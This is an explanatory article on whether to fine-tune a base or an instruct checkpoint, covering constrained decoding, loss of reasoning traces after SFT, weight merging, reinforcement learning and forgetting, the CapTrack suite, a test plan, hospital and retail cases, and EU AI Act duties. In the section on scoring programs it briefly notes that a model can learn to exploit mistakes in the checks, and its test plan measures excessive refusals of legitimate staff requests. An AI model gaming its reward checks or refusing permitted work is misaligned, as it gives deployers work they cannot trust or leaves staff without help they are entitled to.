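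Removing disallowed tokens one step at a time can change which permitted value the model outputs. For example, the allowed values might be "none" and "high" when the model's most likely answer is "normal". The model assigns a probability of 0.70 to the first token "no", nearly all of it for "normal", and 0.25 to "high". The software allows "no" because it could also begin "none", and the model must then complete "none", even though it gave that value a very low probability. Comparing the probabilities of complete values would have selected "high".

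Choi compared free writing with this kind of whole-label choice, using Qwen3-8B to judge whether products matched a search. The model gave a valid label 99.8% of the time when it wrote freely, and choosing between the two complete labels instead raised its accuracy after tuning by only about 0.2 points. Training seemed to increase the model's sensitivity to wording under free writing, from 1.2 to between 1.4 and 1.7 points, but not under whole-label choice. These differences are small, and Choi gives no confidence intervals for them.

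When the output format is fixed, a grammar removes most of an instruct checkpoint's format advantage. It also stops a tuned base model from generating past the end of the output, even if the model never learned the end marker. Labelled examples also remove much of the format advantage. In Nayak and colleagues' extraction test, the two Mistral checkpoints scored within 0.1 points of each other without a grammar.

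A model tuned from an instruct checkpoint still has an advantage in understanding new requests, if it has kept its instruction-following. Suppose the company adds a "language" field to the grammar. Either model must then write the key and a value, but the instruct-tuned one can use the field's description to work out what belongs there. A model tuned from a base checkpoint on only the old fields has to infer this from the field's name, and could give a valid but wrong value on every ticket.

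## What changes with reasoning models and reinforcement learning?

Many developers now release a third kind of checkpoint, a reasoning model such as Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. This reasoning trace sits between an opening and a closing marker. Developers train models to do this with reinforcement learning, SFT on traces from a stronger model (distillation), or both.

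A deployer might choose a reasoning model's checkpoint for problems that take several steps, but company data rarely contain reasoning traces. A support archive, for example, holds the customer's question and the agent's reply but not the agent's reasoning. Fine-tuning on it can remove the model's habit of working through a problem before answering.

### How ordinary answers switch reasoning off

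Suppose the template puts an empty reasoning trace before every training answer, as Qwen3's does by default, so that the closing marker directly follows the opening one. If the model initially gives the closing marker a probability of 0.001 there, that token adds 6.9 to the loss. Every example repeats the same correction, so the model soon learns to close each trace as soon as it opens it.

In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no reasoning trace. For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of chemistry replies with a complete, non-empty trace fell to zero, while accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%, so a deployer who checked only accuracy would have missed the loss.

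On the trained task this loss may be harmless, and it makes replies shorter and cheaper. The damage showed up on other tasks, such as GSM8K's school mathematics problems, where Qwen3-8B wrote a valid trace for only 60% of problems after the chemistry training. It solved 98% of the problems with a valid trace but 80% overall, which implies about 53% on the rest. Some of that gap may come from differences between the problems, since those with valid traces were not a random sample.

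The developer's default format was sometimes the riskier choice. Llama-R1-8B's default is to leave out the reasoning trace, and after fine-tuning on chemistry in that format, none of its replies had a valid trace. When the training data included an empty trace instead, 71% of replies still had a valid one.

A simple remedy is to set the loss mask to 0 on the empty trace, so that training no longer teaches the model to skip its reasoning. With this change, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B still commonly produced valid traces in mathematics and code, and kept many of them in chemistry. But Qwen3-8B's chemistry accuracy peaked at 44% to 47%, compared with 55% when GPT-5-mini supplied traces for the training data.

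After fine-tuning with those supplied traces, Olmo 3 7B Think wrote a valid trace for only 22% of GSM8K problems, compared with 69% with the mask. It usually started a trace but didn't finish it. Twist and colleagues used 256 questions per test and two training runs, so small differences between the remedies mean little.

Reasoning ability may survive such training. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes training a model on a mix in which half the examples were another model's outputs, and each half had its own mode label in the system prompt. The trained model performed worse only under the label used for the other model's outputs, and as well as before under the other label.

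### Merging the reasoning back in

A deployer can also tune on plain answers and repair the model afterwards, rather than prevent the loss. Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested this on the programming language Rust in *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (July 2026). They trained four reasoning models with LoRA on 6,761 tasks with solutions and empty traces. They then merged the old and new weights linearly, as Thomson's developers did, with α as the share of the new weights.

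They chose the largest α at which at least 90% of replies to held-out Rust tasks still contained some reasoning. A model that has stopped reasoning closes its trace immediately, so they only needed to check the first few tokens of each reply. The search needs no correct answers and took less than six minutes for every model.

| Model | Rust score as released | Tuned | Merged | Replies with reasoning, tuned | Replies with reasoning, merged |
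|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker 7B | 53.4 | 56.4 | 59.6 | 0% | 97.4% |
| Apriel 15B | 63.8 | 58.0 | 67.1 | 25.4% | 100% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 44.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 29.4 | 42.0 | 42.2 | 85.1% | 92.5% |

The merge ratio α was 0.25 for OpenThinker, which stopped reasoning between 0.25 and 0.5. Olmo 3 kept reasoning at every ratio, so its α was 1 and the merged model is the same as the tuned one. Rust scores tended to peak at ratios between 0.25 and 0.75, where a model had learned from the examples and could still reason. On average, the merged models gained 7 points and the tuned models gained about 4, but most of that difference comes from Apriel.

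Apriel's gains show in one task, writing a function that finds where a number belongs in a sorted list. The original model got the search right but returned the wrong type of integer, so the code didn't compile. After tuning, the model got the type right without reasoning. The merged model identified the type conflict in its reasoning and fixed it.

Merging also restored abilities outside the task. OpenThinker's score on MATH-500 fell from 78.7 to 35.9 after the Rust training and returned to 78.7 after the merge. When Feng and colleagues trained it to summarise text instead, the score fell to 1.7, and merging brought it back to 77.8. In this case, though, the merge also halved the improvement in summary quality. The whole procedure took an average of 52 minutes on one H200 graphics card and cost less than $3.

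Forcing the reply to open with "Okay" nearly doubled the Olmo 3 base model's mathematics score. Doing the same with the tuned models made them reason again but did not restore their original performance, so tuning must have changed more than the first step.

It is hard to predict which models will stop reasoning after fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues suggest that models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to keep reasoning than distilled models, but Apriel had been through reinforcement learning and still lost most of its reasoning on Rust. The two studies also seem to disagree about Olmo 3. Feng and colleagues counted any non-empty trace, so they would have missed the unfinished traces that Twist and colleagues found. But Olmo 3 lost less than a point on MATH-500 after the Rust training, so it probably finished most of its traces on that benchmark, and the training data or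 settings must explain part of the difference.

In early trials, the method did not improve mathematical proofs, where the result depends on the quality of the reasoning itself. Repeating it for a second task made the models lose their reasoning sooner and forget part of what they had learned.

### One step of reinforcement learning

If a program can check the final answer, the deployer doesn't need to supply reasoning traces. The model generates its own, and reinforcement learning makes those that lead to correct answers more likely.

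Suppose the model attempts one question eight times and gets it right twice. Each right answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average gives every attempt an advantage A, which is 0.75 for the right answers and −0.25 for the wrong ones. Training then lowers

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ Aᵢ log p(yᵢ | x)

where n is the number of attempts and yᵢ is the whole text of attempt i, including its reasoning. Minimizing this raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. In the simplest case, the model has only one right and one wrong answer to choose from, with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75. A step of size 1 on the two logits raises the probability of the right answer to 0.33. Real steps are much smaller and combine many questions.

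If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The starting checkpoint must therefore already solve some of the questions, in a form the program can read. If a base model keeps writing past its answer, the program may not be able to read it, even when the model could do the task. An instruct model's answers vary less, as *Intern-S1* pointed out, so more questions may give eight identical results.

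### Starting from a base

DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) showed that reinforcement learning can work from a base checkpoint. DeepSeek applied it directly to a pretrained model, using rule-based rewards and no prior SFT, and the model began to write long chains of reasoning.

Later work questioned how much of such gains is new ability. Liu and colleagues argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that Qwen2.5 base models already answered mathematics questions well without a template, probably because their pretraining included text in question-and-answer form. An unfamiliar template lowers the starting score, and recovering that loss is then counted as a gain from reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 experiment with "Okay" supports this view, since forcing two tokens raised the base model's MATH-500 score slightly more than Ai2's reinforcement learning had. A fair test of reinforcement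 learning should therefore compare the trained model with the base model under the base model's best prompt.

Few projects have applied the same training recipe to both a base and an instruction-tuned model. *INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, June 2026) did, though its two starting models came from different families. The recipe begins with two copies of one model. The first generates questions and answers from textbook passages, and the second trains on them with reinforcement learning. The first copy receives a high reward for a question if training on it would move the second copy's weights in a direction that improves its results on 800 reference science questions.

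The main runs started from Qwen3 base models. With the 8-billion-parameter base, average scores rose by 6.2 points in general reasoning, 5.4 in mathematics and physics, 2.7 in coding and 1.2 in medicine. Another run started from the post-SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. The table compares the gains on two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Starting checkpoint | Gain on MMLU-Pro | Gain on SuperGPQA |
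|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B base | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B base | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, after SFT | 5.1 | 5.6 |

The base models gained more, but this doesn't show that a base is the better starting point, because Olmo and Qwen had different pretraining. The Olmo checkpoint also hadn't been through preference training or reinforcement learning, so it isn't the model most deployers would download. Chen, Lu and colleagues avoided Qwen3's instruct models because Alibaba's post-training is private, which would have made any gain hard to explain. Running the method on the Olmo 3 base as well would have given a much cleaner comparison. The results show that this kind of training can still help after instruction tuning.

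Another run trained the Qwen3-8B base directly on the 800 reference questions, which is closer to what a deployer with a few hundred scored questions could do. The model then answered 86.5% of those questions correctly, but only 38.4% of 9,038 other questions from the same collection, slightly below INFUSER's 39.2%. It had memorised much of the training set but still improved on the base in all four subject areas.

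Training from a base model can also give very different results between runs. INFUSER trained Qwen3-8B three times, changing only the random seed. Two runs averaged about 33 in mathematics and physics, while the third averaged 28.3 and its answers shrank to around 800 tokens. Adding mathematics problems with checkable answers brought all three runs to between 32 and 33, but lowered scores in each of the other areas by about a point.

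### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Deployers who start from an instruction-tuned checkpoint also care about which existing abilities the training damages. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, using SFT and reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They repeated this with dozens of settings and compared the best trade-offs between new skill and forgetting that each method reached. They measured forgetting with six other tests, including IFEval, MMLU and a coding test. Reinforcement learning left these scores nearly unchanged as the new skill improved. SFT reached similar skill only with substantial losses on these tests, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp drop.

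They explain the difference by how far the model's answers on the new task move from the original ones. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ_y p₀(y) log [p₀(y)/p(y)]

where p₀ is the original model and p the trained one. Suppose a model can answer correctly in its own style or in another style, or answer wrongly. Both kinds of training below raise its accuracy from 60% to 90%.

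| | Right, own style | Right, other style | Wrong | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| After SFT on answers in the other style | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 1.49 |

Reinforcement learning rewards both styles equally, so it preserves their proportions. SFT has to move nearly all the probability to the style in its examples, and this shift doesn't improve accuracy.

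A curve based on KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting across the language-model runs. In a small network that classified digits as odd or even, it accounted for 96%, while measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58%, so weight change is at best a rough guide to forgetting. With the small network, the researchers could also work out which correct labels were closest to the original model's outputs. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of training answers matters more than the algorithm.

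Lai and colleagues reported in the same year that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but attributed this to its use of wrong answers as negative examples. Shenfeld and colleagues tested that explanation on the chemistry task and found that the protection came from training on the model's own output. A version of reinforcement learning that used only the model's own right answers, sampled afresh during training, caused about as little forgetting as the full method. A method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

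The protection isn't complete. When INFUSER's question writer stayed frozen, reinforcement learning lowered the Olmo checkpoint's scores on a medical test and a coding test. Shenfeld and colleagues worked with one 3-billion-parameter language model and did not test refusals of harmful requests. Reinforcement learning can also make a model overconfident, as the calibration experiments showed.

### When a program can score the task

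For such tasks, these results favour starting from an instruct model more than the SFT experiments did. Reinforcement learning stays close to its starting checkpoint, so it should preserve more of an instruct model's ability to follow instructions than SFT does. A base model would also change little, so the deployer would still have to teach it the missing behaviour. This is an inference, because no experiment here compares forgetting between the base and instruct versions of the same model.

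The scoring program has to measure what the deployer wants. In the support-ticket example, a program can compare the product and the urgency with past records, but it can't easily check whether a written reply to the customer is accurate and polite. If it checks only the fields, training doesn't reward the model for getting the rest of the reply right. A model can also learn to exploit mistakes in the checks.

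Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computing. It was the largest item in Thomson's GPU budget, and even INFUSER's small models needed eight H100s. An alternative that needs less computing is to sample several answers from the instruct model, keep those the program marks as right, and use them for SFT. Xie and colleagues improved an instruct model on GSM8K by training it on its own correct solutions, which suggests that this can work. The deployer should draw new samples as the model improves, since answers from the first round cover only questions the model could already solve.

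## How should a deployer choose, and what must be tested?

Practical advice tends to depend on dataset size. In *What Model Should I Use for Fine-tuning?*, Unsloth, which makes a fine-tuning library, recommends the base checkpoint for more than 1,000 rows of data, either checkpoint for 300 to 1,000 good rows, and the instruct checkpoint for fewer than 300. But the guide also recommends starting with instruct models in general, because they accept conversational data directly and need less of it, so a company with 5,000 rows gets two different answers. Unsloth cites no experiment for the thresholds, and its most useful advice is probably to tune both checkpoints and compare them.

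Published comparisons don't support switching from an instruct to a base checkpoint at 1,000 rows. After training on 1,000 medical questions, the small Llama instruct model still scored higher on average than the base. With much larger training sets, the official Mistral base and instruct checkpoints finished level. The number of rows also doesn't show what they teach. A base model that rarely refuses harmful requests will still rarely refuse them after training on 20,000 labelled notes.

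Many teams start from the instruct checkpoint. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting an already aligned model as the common approach, and Thomson's developers and Baseten's engineers took this approach. Ai2 doesn't favour either starting point, and its researchers, Ettinger and colleagues, published every stage of Olmo 3 so that users can start from any of them.

### Getting the right checkpoint

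Developers label their checkpoints differently, so it is easy to download the wrong one. *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of pretrained and post-trained models, lists models with several naming conventions. Google marks the Gemma 3 base with "pt" and the instruct version with "it". The Apertus 1.5 base has "base" in its name, and the finished model has no suffix. The Olmo 3 base is labeled with only a date and a size.

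A hosted fine-tuning service narrows the choice further, because customers can train only the checkpoints it offers. Before uploading data, customers should ask for the exact name of the checkpoint and whether the service adds a chat template. They should also ask whether they can download the trained weights, which they would need later to transfer a change from the base to the instruct model, and whether the service provides token probabilities, which they would need for temperature scaling.

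### What rebuilding an assistant takes

A deployer who wants to turn a base checkpoint into a general assistant can follow a public recipe such as *Tülu 3* (2024), which came with data, code and instructions for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The OLMo 2 team reused it, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that all three stages carried over easily once the team had adjusted the settings.

The recipe needs a lot of examples. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the SFT data for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models contained 939,344 prompts. A company with 250 dialogues has less than 1/3,700 of that number, although it could also use the public data.

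A single SFT run on this data should be cheap for a small model. If the examples average 1,300 tokens, as the conversations in *Inoculation Midtraining* did, two passes would total about 2.4 billion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained Olmo 3 7B at 7,700 tokens per second per GPU. At that speed, the run would take about 90 GPU-hours and cost less than $200 at the $2 per GPU-hour they assume. Real runs are slower, but even at a fifth of that speed it would cost less than $1,000.

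Outside teams can also run the later stages. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, repeated all three stages of Olmo 3 7B Instruct on Ai2's data. It ran SFT on the base for two epochs, preference training for one epoch on eight GPUs, and reinforcement learning for 450 steps with eight answers per question. The last two stages started from Ai2's own checkpoints, so the study did not rebuild the model from the base in one continuous run.

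Costs rise quickly with larger models and reasoning. For Olmo 3 Think 32B, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates for SFT, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, for a total of 36,864 GPU-hours, or about $74,000. They later extended the reinforcement learning by 21 days on 224 GPUs, adding 112,896 GPU-hours, or about $226,000. An instruct model without long reasoning would cost less.

A deployer who rebuilds post-training also takes on the work of finding faults that the official instruct model's developer may already have fixed. For example, OLMo 2's developers noticed that training prompts mentioning a date cutoff were associated with models inventing cutoff dates and opening replies with "As an AI language model". They removed those prompts from the data for two later model sizes.

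### CapTrack: measuring what tuning changed

Thede and colleagues, most of them at Thomson Reuters, built CapTrack to measure forgetting more broadly than accuracy tests do. It compares a tuned model with its starting checkpoint in three areas:

- what the model can do when prompted well, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in other languages
- what it does by default, such as refusing, and how long and complete its answers are
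- how reliably it follows instructions, formats, tool-calling rules and commitments made earlier in a conversation.

The suite draws about 19,300 test items from 28 public benchmarks. For a score where higher is better, the change is

(score after − score before) / score before

so a fall from 80 to 72 counts as −10%. Thede and colleagues call a loss of 1% to 5% minor, up to 10% moderate, up to 20% major and anything beyond that catastrophic.

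One of their examples shows why a couple of familiar benchmarks aren't enough. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval, but its score across other languages fell by 16.4%.

The main experiments covered seven instruct models with 4 to 80 billion parameters, trained on legal or medical data. The SFT set had 60,000 examples, half from the domain, and the preference set had 126,000, 40% from the domain. SFT caused by far the most forgetting. In a check with matched training conditions, the average change was −12.66% after SFT and −2.71% after DPO, so the difference in data explains little of the gap. DPO after SFT recovered part of the loss. Reinforcement learning, tested only on medium-sized models with legal data, caused about as little average forgetting as DPO but did more harm to instruction-following and related skills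 in some models.

Model families also differed widely. The table gives the change after SFT on legal data, averaged over the sizes in each family.

| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Coverage of the expected content | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of lists, tables and similar formatting | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |

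Some of these losses may be welcome. A law firm might prefer shorter answers with fewer bullet points, and Thede and colleagues accept that the judgement depends on the use. The change is least clearly a loss on a test with incomplete tasks, where Gemma's compliance rate fell by 54.9% because the models declined more often. Declining may be the right response to an incomplete task. Llama declined less often after training on HotpotQA, so SFT can either increase or decrease abstention.

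No remedy worked in every case. Replacing the legal data with general Tülu 3 data helped some abilities and hurt others. Lowering the LoRA rank or merging with the original weights reduced forgetting, but also reduced the gain on legal tasks. Thomson's developers later got better results from merging, but with far longer training runs.

CapTrack has two gaps as a guide to choosing between base and instruct checkpoints. Thede and colleagues tuned only instruct models, and the suite doesn't test calibration. Measuring change from the starting checkpoint would also favor base models. If tuning raised a base model's IFEval score from 36 to 54, that would count as a 50% gain. An instruct model that fell from 80 to 72 would show a 10% loss, yet it would still follow instructions much better than the tuned base model.

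### A test plan

Deployers should compare each candidate with the untouched instruct model, given a carefully written prompt. The candidates are the tuned instruct model, the tuned base model and, where both checkpoints exist, a transfer from the base. Deployers should train the candidates on the same examples but search for each one's learning rate separately.

| Behaviour | Test material | What to record |
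|---|---|---|
| The task | Real cases kept out of training | Accuracy overall and for each category |
| Refusals | Harmful requests, some worded like the task data | Share that get a harmful answer |
| Excessive refusals | Alarming but legitimate requests from staff | Share answered properly |
| Abstention | Unanswerable questions paired with answerable ones | Share declined in each group |
| Pressure from users | Objections to right answers, and corrections of wrong ones | Share of answers changed in each group |
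| Confidence | Labelled cases from real use | Errors above the threshold, and how well confidence ranks answers |
| Format | Requests sent through the real serving software | Valid output, correct values and a proper stop |
| New instructions | A changed field, language or length, plus IFEval | Share followed |
| Side effects | Open questions unrelated to the task, other languages and long conversations | Change from the baseline |

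A public assistant needs all of these tests, but a classifier that can output only ten labels can skip most of them. The deployer should write down the acceptable limits before seeing any scores, because afterwards it is tempting to excuse whichever loss comes with the best task result. The tests should run on the whole system, with the same prompt, compression and filters that users will get. They should also run on the model without its filters, since a filter can hide that the model now refuses fewer harmful requests.

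Small test sets leave a lot of uncertainty. If none of 300 harmful prompts gets a harmful answer, the true rate could still be about 1%. That may be fine for an internal tool but not for a service that receives a million requests a month.

### Case 1: 20,000 labelled hospital notes

A hospital wants a model to sort clinical notes into a fixed set of categories. It has 20,000 labeled notes, and nobody will chat with the model.

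| Start | What it supplies | What the hospital must add |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Usually better-calibrated label probabilities before tuning | Familiarity with the labels, from the training data |
| Instruct | Some ability to apply a written definition of each label | A check that it labels notes about overdoses or assaults and doesn't refuse them |

Whether it starts from a base or an instruct checkpoint, the hospital needs to include a category for notes that don't contain enough information and correct the model's confidence after tuning. If the software allows only the permitted labels, the model can't give dangerous advice or keep writing after its answer. The hospital then has little use for the conversational behaviour that makes an instruct checkpoint valuable, so the base checkpoint is a reasonable first choice.

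The evidence for this choice is limited, though, and task training can remove the base model's advantage in calibration. The hospital can afford to try both. Two passes over 16,000 notes of 1,000 tokens each would take a little over an hour on one GPU at Olmo 3 7B's training speed. Even at a tenth of that speed, each run would cost about $23.

Half of the other 4,000 notes can be used to choose settings and fit the temperature, and the rest for the final test. All notes from one patient must go into the same part. Otherwise, details learned from a patient's other notes may inflate the model's test score. The test notes should ideally come from the most recent months, since staff change how they write.

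Suppose the tuned instruct model alone is right on 70 of the 2,000 test notes, the tuned base alone is right on 50, and they agree on the rest. The instruct model leads by 20 notes, or 1 percentage point. The standard error of that difference is

√(70 + 50 − 20²/2,000) / 2,000 ≈ 0.55 percentage points

so the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 2.1 points. This result wouldn't be enough to reverse the choice, but the same lead on a test four times as large would be.

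The hospital should also compare the errors that remain after staff review as many notes as they can. If they can review 200 of the 2,000 notes, it should send them each model's 200 least certain answers and count that model's mistakes among the other 1,800. If the instruct model makes clearly fewer mistakes there, switching would be justified even if overall accuracy were equal. Rare categories need separate attention, because one that makes up 1% of notes will appear only about 20 times in the test.

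If doctors expect to redefine categories every few months, the instruct checkpoint's ability to use a new written definition could matter more than a point of accuracy. The hospital doesn't need either language model if a simple linear classifier does as well as both.

### Case 2: 250 customer dialogues

A retailer wants an assistant that answers customers in its own style. It has 250 good dialogues between customers and staff.

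| Start | What it supplies | What the retailer must add |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Language and general knowledge | Almost all assistant behaviour, including refusals, abstention, stopping and following new instructions |
| Instruct | A working assistant with its developer's safeguards | Product facts, the retailer's procedures and protection against losing what the model already does |

The instruct checkpoint is clearly the better starting point here, and Unsloth's rule leads to the same choice. The model can learn from the dialogues how the retailer greets people and handles a return, but they are no substitute for hundreds of thousands of general examples.

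They also can't teach the whole catalogue, and training on facts the model doesn't know may encourage it to make others up. Prices and return rules should go into the prompt from a current database. The retailer should first try this with the unmodified instruct model, adding a few of its best dialogues as examples. If that answers customers' questions equally well, the retailer has no reason to fine-tune.

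If the style is still wrong, the retailer can tune the model gently, with a small LoRA rank and a low learning rate. The data should include harmful requests paired with refusals, questions the assistant can't answer, and customers who object to a correct reply. Preference training may be safer. Staff could pick the better of two replies from the model, so the training examples would be close to the model's own way of writing. CapTrack found much less forgetting with this method, though its preference set was about 500 times as large as the retailer's collection.

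Fifty dialogues held back for testing are too few to give a precise comparison on their own. If staff compare replies without knowing which model wrote them and prefer the tuned model's in 30 of 50 cases, the 95% interval for the true preference rate is about 46% to 74%, which includes an even split. The retailer would do better to have staff write a few hundred more test questions, which is easier than writing complete dialogues.

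If the tuned model improves in style but gives more harmful or made-up answers than the baseline, the retailer should repair it, try a transfer from the base, or go back to prompting. A tuned base would become attractive only if it matched the instruct model on the whole test plan after someone had redone post-training. That could happen if no official instruct model worked well in the customers' language and a capable team was willing to build one.

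### Who answers for the changed model

Even if a model can be downloaded, its licence may forbid commercial use or the distribution of modified weights, or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) doesn't count a licence with such restrictions as free and open source, though it allows proportionate limits on dangerous uses. A deployer should read the terms for the exact checkpoint and the separate terms for any public post-training data it uses. If it transfers weights between two checkpoints, it needs permission to use both.

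The EU AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as documenting it and having a copyright policy. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't specify what kind of change creates a new model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

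The European Commission gives the same criterion on its help pages for the Act. If a company can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

Neither case comes close to the limit. For a given model, compute is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. Olmo 3 7B was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, so a third would be about 2 trillion. The hospital's two passes over 16,000 notes come to 32 million tokens, less than 1/60,000 of that. Redoing SFT with 2.4 billion tokens would also stay far below the limit, so starting from the base wouldn't make the hospital a model provider either.

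With a hosted service, it can be less obvious who modified the model. The Commission decides this case by case and says control over the weights may be an important factor.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that crosses the limit has to document only its own changes and new training data. The guidelines aren't legally binding, according to the same page, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

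A deployer that stays below the limit is still responsible for the finished system. A company that builds a model into a system and puts it into service may be the provider of that system, which the Act regulates separately from the model. The retailer has to tell customers they are talking to a machine. The hospital's duties depend on what the labels are for. Software that forms part of a medical device can count as high-risk, but software that sorts notes for an archive may not.

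High-risk systems need a conformity assessment before use, and a substantial modification can require a new one. Retraining might count as such a modification, so the hospital should keep a record of each checkpoint, dataset and test result. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank, reports that lawmakers have agreed to postpone the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028, and that the AI Office is preparing guidance on substantial modification. The Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act, so the hospital must check separately whether privacy and medical law allow it to train on patients' notes.
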